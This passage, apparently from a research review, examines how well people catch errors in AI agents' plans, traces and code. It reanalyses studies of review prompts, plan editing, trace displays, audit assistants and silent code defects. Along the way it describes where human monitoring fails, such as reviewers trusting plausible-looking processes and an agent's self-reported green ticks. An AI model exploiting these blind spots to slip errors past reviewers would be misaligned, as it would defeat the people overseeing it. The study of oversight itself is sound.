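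Other designs need fewer assumptions. If reviewers rate how sure they are that an item is faulty, experimenters can calculate both rates at every cut-off. Plotting the pairs gives a curve, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one. Experimenters can also show reviewers a faulty and a sound version together and ask which is faulty. This removes the criterion, but people who use agents rarely have a sound version to compare with, so it measures what they can distinguish rather than what they would approve.

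### What counts as catching an error

Suppose the agent has bought museum tickets for Sunday instead of Saturday. A reviewer may suspect an error and reject the purchase without knowing what is wrong, identify the date as the error, explain that the user asked for Saturday, or fix the error by exchanging the tickets. Researchers can count any of these as a catch, and the reported detection rate depends on which they choose.

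The catch rate depends on what counts as catching an error. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, it was 50% for noticing that the agent had estimated the aquarium's youth price, but zero for repairing the error, because none of the participants who noticed worked out the correct answer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, the catch rate for the 71 silent defects is 49% if producing evidence of a defect is enough, 42% if recognising it is required, and 39% if repairing it is required.

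The most lenient standard counts a rejection as a detection even when the reason for it is unrelated to the error. Someone who turns down the museum booking because they dislike the website would be credited with catching the wrong date. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues checked the reasons their AI reviewers gave and found that 98% of correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

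Whether a catch should require a correct explanation depends on what the review is for. Refusing a dangerous command prevents the damage even if the reviewer can't explain the danger, but a vague suspicion about a finished report doesn't get the mistake fixed. Either way, the same standard should apply to sound items. If experimenters require a correct explanation for a catch but count every unexplained rejection of a sound item as a false alarm, they will make reviewers look worse than they are.

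Ghosh and colleagues compared reviewers' written feedback by hand with the list of planted errors to see what they had noticed. They marked feedback wrong if it missed the error or claimed an error in a sound plan. This method gives no credit for lucky rejections, but it also penalises people who notice an error and don't bother to write it down. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by offering a bonus for high-quality feedback.

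Coding written answers also depends on the coders' own judgement, so researchers have two people code the same answers and calculate Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance and 1 if they agree completely. In Chen and colleagues' study, two people classified 103 of the reasons without knowing which condition each came from, and kappa was 0.87. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the coders sorted participants' messages to the agent by purpose, and kappa was lower, at 0.63.

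### Unsure answers, time and confidence

A reviewer may have good reason not to answer yes or no. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted "insufficient information" for some tasks in their second study, but allowed only "Yes" or "No" in their last study.

Suppose reviewers see 20 faulty items, reject 8, approve 8 and are unsure about 4. The catch rate is 40% if unsure answers count as misses, 60% if they count as catches and 50% if they are left out. Leaving them out rewards people who say "unsure" whenever an item is difficult. *Socially fluent AI*, in which participants judged whether their teammates were AI or human, excluded "Not sure" answers from d′ but separately reported how often participants gave them. For agents, a sensible choice would depend on what the software does after an unsure answer. If the agent stops until the user has checked, the answer works like a rejection.

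Time spent checking is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Longer checking may have helped them find the defect, but people who find a defect also spend time fixing it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their last study by stopping the timer when participants gave their verdict, before they rated their confidence and explained their answer. More time also doesn't guarantee better judgements. Benk and Miller's participants took an average of 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

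Experiments need to measure confidence separately from detection because people can stay confident when they are wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

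Confidence does sometimes track accuracy. In *TraceMind* (2026), a study of people creating content with a language model, participants rated their confidence about pieces of information that they might or might not have taken in. Among the 58 who had both right and wrong answers, average confidence was 4.22 when they were right and 2.75 when they were wrong. But people who can tell whether they remember something may not be able to tell whether they have overlooked something. A reviewer who never thought to test refunds, for example, has no particular reason to feel unsure about them.

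### How certain is a catch rate?

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For the three of six participants who noticed the estimated aquarium price, the interval is 19% to 81%, using the Wilson method. For Anthropic's far larger experiment with 1,053 paid testers, scalex.dev cites a miss rate of 86.4%, or a catch rate of 13.6%. If each tester made one decision, the interval is about 12% to 16%. This estimate applies only to the command and setting Anthropic tested.

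The calculation is also wrong if it treats several decisions by the same person as independent, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful every time. If m decisions by one person have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent decisions. With a correlation of 0.2, eight decisions by one person are equal to about 3.3 independent ones, and the 96 judgements from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' 12 participants are equal to about 40.

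Errors differ as well as people. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants repaired 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. A model with random effects for both participants and errors can take this into account:

log-odds of a catch = average + effect of the condition + participant's tendency + difficulty of the error

The condition might be a new display or a warning. The model treats both participants and errors as samples, so the uncertainty about the condition's effect accounts for new people and new errors, especially if the model also lets the effect vary from one error to another.

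Few of the experiments account for variation in both reviewers and tasks. Ghosh and colleagues used random effects for participants but treated their five tasks as fixed, so their results apply to other people doing the same tasks. Chen and colleagues repeated their main analysis 19 times, leaving out a different task each time, and the effect of a more detailed trace barely changed. This is good evidence that no single task produced the result, but with only five models, they could not conclude much about AI reviewers in general.

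A more elaborate statistical model also brings more chances for mistakes, so its results should be compared with the raw rates. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the group that had to identify the plan's assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures but the least accurate in the model. The tasks with planted errors were also harder in the raw figures but easier in the model. Adjusting for differences between participants can hardly explain this second reversal, because everyone did all five tasks. Both reversals would make sense if the labels had been swapped, so that the model was predicting inaccurate feedback.

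## How the format of plans and action records changes detection

The possible swap of labels in Ghosh and colleagues' model affects their advice to designers, which is to ask people what an agent's plan assumes before asking whether the plan is good enough. If the labels are correct, asking about assumptions makes reviewers perform worse.

The question is one example of an explanation format, the way software presents a plan, action or result to a reviewer and justifies it. Other researchers have let people edit the plan, redrawn the agent's trace as a flowchart or checklist, or given reviewers an AI assistant that answers questions about the trace.

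### Asking reviewers to question a plan

Ghosh and colleagues' 214 participants first rated how ready each plan and draft was for use. The software then interrupted three of the four groups with a "cognitive forcing function", which makes people stop and think before they continue, as checklists do in medicine and aviation.

| Condition | People | What participants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
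| Assumptions | 45 | Choose at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Name the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

Participants then rated the work again and wrote their feedback. Each person got the same type of prompt in all five tasks.

The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). The published effect size (a Cramér's V of 0.19) corresponds to a gap of roughly 16 to 19 percentage points, unless nearly everyone or hardly anyone missed the errors. The test treated each person's three judgements of flawed work as independent. If those judgements had a correlation of 0.2, the p-value would be about 0.04, and the difference would be barely significant.

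No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions prompt and no prompt. The raw results therefore favor the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt, but give little reason to add a prompt where there was none. The assumptions group changed their readiness ratings more often than the group without a prompt (p = 0.03), but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Changing a rating also doesn't necessarily improve it.

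The group that answered the assumptions prompt rejected sound work least often, although the differences between groups were not significant. There is therefore no sign that the prompt worked by making people suspicious of everything.

Participants' opinions of the prompts didn't match these results, most clearly when the two prompts were combined. Participants rated the combination as more helpful than either prompt alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues write that people found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the ratings for these two did not differ significantly. In interviews with 12 other people who had tried both prompts, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if prompt.

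Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the assumptions prompt did better because a plan's steps already contain assumptions, whereas a what-if question requires people to imagine a different course of events. One interviewee had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. The assumptions prompt led this person back to a specific step that relied on information missing from the source material.

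A simpler explanation, though, is that hints in the assumptions prompt may have mattered more than the kind of thinking it was meant to encourage. GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for each step, which participants saw as answer options alongside a distractor, so they had hints about what to question. The what-if prompt used the same template for every plan and gave no such hints. Participants' written comments showed slightly more signs of what-if reasoning in the assumptions group, and more analysis of the plan's arguments in the what-if group, the reverse of what the researchers intended.

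### Does the assumptions prompt help or harm?

In the experiment's mixed-effects model as printed, the assumptions group's odds of a correct judgement were 0.45 times those of the group without a prompt. Appendix C of the paper codes a correct judgement as 1 and anything else as 0. The last column below shows what the estimates would be if the data were coded the other way round.

| Condition | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Adjusted accuracy if the coding was reversed |
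|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

In the raw results, accuracy was highest with the assumptions prompt, followed by both prompts, no prompt, and the what-if prompt. The reversed column gives the same order, and the printed column gives the opposite order. Yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the model as consistent with the raw results, and say it suggests that the assumptions prompt made incorrect judgements less likely. Their description makes sense only if the printed percentages are error rates.

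In the appendix, the researchers also interpret one result in opposite ways. They describe a trend toward lower accuracy among people who changed their readiness rating, but elsewhere say these people were less likely to make mistakes. The printed model also implies that people who score high on open-minded thinking are worse at judging AI work, which would be surprising. A weaker result supports the coding as printed, under which people who enjoy thinking hard were slightly more accurate (p = 0.07). Reversing the coding would make them slightly less accurate.

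Reversed coding is the most likely explanation, but this is an inference: the researchers do not mention it, and they report as a key finding that the assumptions group had the lowest adjusted accuracy. If the coding was reversed, the odds of a correct judgement were about 2.2 times as high with the assumptions prompt as without a prompt (p = 0.002). This would be the experiment's best evidence that the prompt helps, and would supply the evidence missing from the raw comparison.

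Even then, the published figures would need checking. In a second set of comparisons, the 19-point gap between the assumptions group and the group without a prompt has a p-value of 0.33, while the 9-point gap between the assumptions group and the group with both prompts has a p-value of 0.06. The larger gap would normally have the smaller p-value, since the two comparison groups are almost the same size, so these p-values may also be mislabeled. Rerunning the model on the original data would settle this. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the assumptions prompt did better than the what-if prompt, and that its advantage over no prompt is unproven.

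### Letting people edit the plan

Software can let people edit a plan instead of asking them questions about it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, wrote the plans and carried them out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest could not. In each group, about half could approve or correct every action as the agent worked.

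Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. The model produced the flaws itself, but the researchers knew about them when they chose the tasks. The table shows results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plans nor correct the actions.

| Task | Expert rating of the plan (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
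| Paying a credit card debt | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants distrusted 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, so they could barely tell them apart.

The scoring makes this look somewhat worse than it was. He et al. asked participants whether carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome, but scored their answers against an expert rating of the plan. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counted as a mistake, although the agent usually completed that task correctly, while trusting the Japan plan counted as good judgement when the agent nearly always failed. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust, since it failed every time and 89% of participants trusted it.

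The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, and participants who could edit plans had a "split step" button that would fix the problem. Of these 121 participants, 104 edited at least one plan during the study, but only about 14 ended up with both exchanges done correctly.

That was still better than the complete failure without editing, but people also damaged sound plans. The average quality of all three fell with editing. Success on the alarm task dropped from 95% to 75% among people who couldn't correct the agent's actions, and from 89% to 82% among those who could. Across all six tasks, average plan quality was slightly lower with editing than without it. Participants also reported more mental effort and frustration, and editing did not improve their judgement of which plans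 to trust.

Checking actions one by one helped with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Even so, success rose from 3–6% to only 22–23%. The edit and approval buttons let people fix faults but did little to help them notice any.

### Redrawing the agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to guide reviewers to the fault. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, and everyone in the third was new.

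In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work using the ordinary trace display. Nine of the 12 found parts of it wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. Some noticed a possible problem but did not pursue it. One person saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the relevant recipes, although the heading above them was visible.

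For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter formats. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation format gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the search covered Friday trains. Participants could still open the full trace.

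Each participant judged three finished answers in each format, two of them wrong and one right.

| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

Participants judged both wrong and right answers most accurately with the list of requirements and assumptions, so they caught more errors without raising more false alarms. But each format had its own three tasks, which may explain the difference. With the flowchart, participants judged a list of family hikes in Yellowstone and a link to a particular release of the dog genome. With the list of requirements, they judged two lists of gyms near a landmark, which were probably easier to check because they could use a map.

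The scoring also differed between formats, which made a high score easier to get with citations. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response to both of the wrong answers in the citation format, but to only one of the two in each of the other formats.

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Even if the tasks had been equally hard, the 95% confidence intervals would be wide, at about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and 45% to 81% for the list of requirements. The researchers would have needed about 54 independent judgements per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

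Extra checking may also explain part of the advantage. Participants spent longest on wrong answers when they had the list of requirements, and they consulted the original trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. Several found the list hard to connect with what the agent had done, which may have helped them by making them go back to the evidence.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

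The third study was a fairer comparison because this time Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues balanced the tasks and the order of the displays across participants. They built a new display that combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item took the reviewer to the relevant text or screenshot.

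They reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two means in units of standard deviation. They count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people caught an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 |
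| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the sound runs, because participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either display.

The new display may have helped people catch errors faster, by about 40 seconds on average, but the 95% confidence interval for this effect (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. The largest effect in the study was on confidence in missed errors, and its interval (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero.

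If the confidence effect is real, it is a serious drawback. With the old display, people were about equally confident whether they had caught or missed an error, but with the new one they were more confident when they had missed it. A user who relied on confidence to decide which answers to recheck would tend to choose the wrong ones.

The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared the lists by hand, following the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met was shown with a green tick. That tick looked like the result of an independent check. One participant was wary of this and said a tick made the system look completely certain.

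The setting may also have hidden some of the new display's benefit. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would produce similar accuracy with any display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The display might help hurried users more than it helped these participants, who had five minutes per answer and knew that a researcher was watching.

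### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

In the second study, the most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One participant wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others said they would have worked in much the same way.

Agents often follow a reasonable process and still get the answer wrong. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and 85% of those that end in a wrong one. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 53% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85)). Reviewers would learn far more from the one screenshot that shows whether the agent picked the right day for the museum visit.

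A summary of the process can still expose a missing step. One participant noticed from the flowchart for the Yellowstone hikes that the agent had never checked whether the people recommending a hike had children, a check the task required. But a box labelled "read the reviews" looks the same whether the agent read them properly or misunderstood them. Summaries leave out the details of execution, where many of Magentic-UI's errors were.

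A record of what the agent did also shows little of what it failed to do. One participant complained that citations made reviewers follow the agent's path, so they couldn't check the answer against other sources. Another preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two formats gave an impression of confidence.

Evidence on the screen could also mislead people. Some people accepted a wrong answer because they could see supporting material for each criterion, and some had not opened all the screenshots. In the third study, people cited a reasonable process less often when they accepted wrong answers, but one participant accepted a result because the steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Like a sensible plan, a sensible list of requirements can reassure people even if the agent has not met the requirements.

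### Giving the reviewer an audit assistant

A trace can also be too long to read, however well it is laid out. The *DiscoveryAgent* study tested an AI assistant that could search a scientific research agent's records and answer questions about them. Eight reviewers had an hour to look for the errors in an AI-generated paper. Four of them had the assistant and the records. The other four had only the paper and the code, and were not allowed to use any AI tools.

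| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| Planted errors found per person (out of 36) | 3.50 | 0.25 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 14 of 33 | 1 of 21 |

The researchers describe this as finding 14 times as many errors. The group without the assistant found only one planted error in total, so finding a second would have halved the ratio to seven. Even with the assistant, reviewers found just under 10% of the planted errors on average.

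The two groups also differed in more than one way, because only the group with the assistant had an AI tool, records of the agent's work and an interface for searching them. An ordinary coding assistant with access to the paper and the code might have produced much of the same gain. The choice of errors probably favoured the assistant too, because the experimenters designed them to misrepresent results in the code or the records and removed the ones they considered easy.

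Some of the other problems that people reported may have been real. An AI-generated paper may well contain errors that nobody planted, and only matches with the 36 on the list counted in the scoring. The assistant also made at least one mistake. It reported a numerical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim after a participant pointed to a figure in the paper that contradicted it.

A separate test in *DiscoveryAgent* shows more directly how the organisation of records affects detection, though the reviewers were AI models. The experimenters altered 25 of 50 claims from a research report and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of altered claims found with the share of flagged claims that had been altered. A perfect score is 1. The best auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone.

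Auditors did less well with the records of two other research systems, and some of their failures were related to where the evidence was. In one report, a coverage figure had been inflated from 44.3% to 58.7%. The relevant summary referred to another file instead of giving the true figure, and only three of six auditors noticed the change. Another altered report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and evaluate it. The evidence for this was scattered across several experiments, and all three auditors missed the omission. A human reviewer with only an hour would probably struggle even more to connect such evidence.

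### Checking step-by-step reasoning

Reviewers sometimes check an AI's written reasoning instead of its actions on websites or files. The usual format is a chain of thought, a text in which the model works through a problem step by step. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared this format with three interactive ones (iCoT, iPoT and iGraph) in a controlled user study. People verified the reasoning faster and more accurately with the interactive formats.

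iGraph may have succeeded where Magentic-UI's flowchart did poorly because the two kinds of review differ in where the evidence is. When people check reasoning, a faulty step is usually in the text in front of them, so a clearer layout can make it easier to spot. A web agent's step may read well even though the agent misread a page or never opened it, and a diagram of the steps doesn't help reviewers catch that unless it leads them to the page. All three interactive formats also did better than plain text, so interactivity may have mattered more than any particular layout.

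### What the more helpful formats have in common

The more promising formats replaced the broad question of whether the work was good with narrower ones that reviewers could answer by checking evidence. In the assumptions prompt, reviewers were asked what a particular step relied on. The list of requirements showed them what to look for, and its later version linked each item to the evidence. The audit assistant could find the code behind a claim. By contrast, the what-if prompt was about events that had not happened, the flowchart encouraged people to judge the process as a whole, and the plan editor left them to find the fault themselves.

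This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The assumptions prompt has a clear advantage only over another prompt. The list of requirements did best in a study with unbalanced tasks, but in a study with balanced tasks, people using its successor caught no more errors than people using the old display. The audit trial had eight participants and changed several things at once. The study of interactive reasoning supports clearer layouts, but it can't show whether they help when the evidence lies outside the text.

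Most of these formats also depend on someone writing good questions. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o write the possible assumptions in advance, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared their lists by hand. In a working product, the agent or another model would have to do this for every task, and could leave out the assumption that caused the error. If an agent books museum tickets for Sunday instead of Saturday and doesn't detect the mistake, its checklist will have a tick next to "Saturday". Reviewers who trust the tick have less reason to check the ticket than they would without a checklist.

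A stronger experiment would therefore use lists that the software writes itself, including any mistakes. It would show every error in every format, with different people seeing each version, and include enough correct work to measure false alarms. It would also need about 220 independent judgements of faulty work per format, nearly ten times as many as in the Magentic-UI comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 52% to 65%.

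## Errors that survive visible checks in finished work

Automated tests, which run code and compare the result with the right answer, give programmers a more independent check than an agent's own checklist. But a test covers only the cases its writer thought of, so faulty code can pass every test. Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people catch such faults before handing in the work.

The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks that resembled small jobs for a gym's software. A coding agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could then edit it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent about it. Before handing in the code, they had to run automated checks on it, and it had to pass. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

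Participants did two rounds of three tasks. Each round had one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The visible failures were crude, such as an empty result, and a comment beside the failed check explained the problem. To find the silent defects, participants had to read the code, think about the requirements or run a test of their own. One participant did nothing in the last silent-defect task, which left 71 silent-defect cases. Participants repaired 28 of these, or 39%.

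### The missing refund

In the billing task, the code had to work out how much each gym member owed. Approved charges count towards the total, cancelled charges don't, and refunds reduce it. The faulty version treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. Suppose a participant tries three tests:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
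| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The first two tests give correct results. A participant who stops there has more reason to trust the code but has learned nothing about how it handles refunds. The third test reveals the defect immediately.

Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect repaired it, the highest share for any task.

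| Task | Silent defect | Repaired | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading instead of the latest one | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
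| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Class times | Merges classes that follow each other without a break | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |

Billing was probably easiest because refunds were one of the three kinds of entry the code had to handle, so anyone who tested each kind would find the defect. The class-times defect was a single extra character, "<=" where the code needed "<". To expose it, a participant had to think of testing two classes that meet at the same minute.

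With only about 12 people per task, the rate for each task is imprecise, but the 95% confidence intervals for billing (47% to 91%) and class times (1% to 35%) don't overlap. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects were chosen. The researchers did not notice such large differences in difficulty when they piloted the tasks.

### Where the checking went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed each participant's test runs, edits and messages to the agent to see how far the checking got in each of the 71 cases.

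| Stage reached | Cases | What went wrong before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | In 6 cases, the participant relied on the required checks alone |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | In 23 cases, the extra checks were too general |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 | In 5 cases, the participant examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect |
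| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | In 5 cases, the participant didn't see what the evidence meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | In 4 cases, the repair failed |
| Repaired the defect | 26 | |

Participants repaired two more defects without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code and editing it directly.

Most participants made an effort, but in 29 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they had not examined any particular risk. Many reran the example that came with the task or asked the agent to check its own work. One copied the task's instructions to the agent and told it to handle edge cases. Another had the agent write the tests. An agent that has misunderstood refunds may write tests with the same misunderstanding, and passing those tests then adds little to the first pass.

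A participant who did better noticed that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior." This person tested that requirement separately, and the code failed. Participants mainly struggled to work out what to test. Once they had produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases and repaired it in 26 of those 30.

The stages are based on visible actions, though, so someone who silently considered refunds while reading the code would leave no record of it. Some of the 23 "general" cases may have involved more thought than that label suggests. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they repaired the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, which is consistent with careful reading.

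### Confidence, time and skill

Participants were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had repaired one. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for repaired defects and 4.12 for missed ones, and in the second round it was 4.22 and 3.94. These differences are far too small to identify which code should be checked again.

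The more informative ratings of thoroughness worked best for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they made the repair. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than others, so a manager could not use the ratings to find the most careful reviewer. Participants rated themselves after each task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

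The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart rate with a watch, but neither reliably distinguished repaired defects from missed ones.

Participants spent longer on tasks in which they recognised the defect, but more time did not always lead to a repair. They averaged 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where only one person repaired the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task.

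Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the trend was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### After feedback and after a visible failure

After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) in the first round to 51.4% (18 of 35) in the second.

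Their checks became more effective in the second round but not more frequent, with about 91% of cases involving some extra checking in both rounds. The share of cases in which they produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which they recognised it rose from 31% to 54%. When they had evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After adjustment for differences between tasks, only the increases in recognition and repair were statistically significant.

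Every participant received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of practice. The feedback also made at least one participant suspect a trap. In the second round, the researchers repeated each participant's order of correct, silently faulty and visibly failing code, so an observant participant could have guessed which task to distrust.

A visible failure had no overall effect on how well people caught silent defects. Participants repaired 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. But timing seemed to matter, since participants repaired 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after the visible failure and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more alert and that a single success undid this.

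The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from only six. The second is also suspiciously low. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate should have fallen back to around 39%, not to 9%. The six people may have been weaker at finding defects, or the result may be partly chance. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive, and a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

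The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent. Repairing 40% of 35 defects means 14 repairs, but the counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. The p-value from one of the paper's tests (0.023) fits 13 of 24 better than 12 of 24, so the 12 should probably be 13. That correction would not change the conclusion.

### Reviewing the checks instead of the code

If the required checks miss defects, an AI could write better ones for people to review instead of the code. One such check is an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a given condition is false. For the billing task, an assertion could check that a member's total equals approved charges minus refunds. This assertion is much shorter than the program, but reviewing it helps only if the reviewer can tell whether it is right.

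Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged 10 assertions about short functions, and about half of the assertions were wrong. The errors occurred naturally in the output of older OpenAI models. The researchers chose functions for which the models had produced both a correct assertion and one with a logical error.

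Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. In signal detection theory, those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a response bias (c) of about 0.3. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI output, and the positive c is consistent with that. Low sensitivity was the larger problem, though, because participants with the same d′ and no bias would still have judged only about 62% of the assertions correctly.

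The largest gap was for a function that lists the numbers two lists have in common, without duplicates. Of the participants, 92% accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% rejected the incorrect one, which required a shared number to appear twice if the first list contained it twice. For another function, the problem was the reverse, and only 18% accepted the correct assertion.

The incorrect assertions in this experiment raised an error for at least one correct result. A programmer may notice such a mistake when good code fails the check, but one who trusts the assertion may change the good code to satisfy it. A silent defect is more likely to get past an incomplete assertion, such as one that doesn't check refunds. Participants also rated how complete each assertion was. For the correct assertions, these ratings correlated at only 0.18 with an independent measure of how many bugs the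 assertion could detect. The researchers take this as a sign that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but the correlation is too weak for developers to rely on that sense when choosing checks.

Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Some assertions came with an AI-written comment, and the researchers varied how well it matched the assertion. Participants did worst when the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions. They judged 54% of those assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment, although that difference may be due to chance. Yet they were more confident with the incomplete comment (4.25 out of 5) than with no comment (3.99), a statistically significant difference.

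Participants in the coding study spent longer when they found a defect, and Kaufman and colleagues' experiment also helps to explain why. Its participants had nothing to repair, yet they took an average of 123 seconds to correctly reject an assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. For correct assertions, right and wrong judgements took about the same time. Finding an error therefore seems to take longer than missing one, even without a repair, but some of the extra time may have gone on confirming a suspicion. When 10 other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, they often suspected an error first and then worked through an example to make sure.

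These programmers found it easier to judge assertions that they could compare with the function's description point by point. Such a comparison works well for finding a missing requirement but less well for finding a subtle mistake in the logic. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

Experience did not predict accuracy in the larger experiment, unlike in the coding study. A possible reason is that skilled programmers are better at inventing tests and repairing code, which the assertion task did not require. The trend in the coding study was also weak enough that it may not be real.

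### Doctors checking AI drafts

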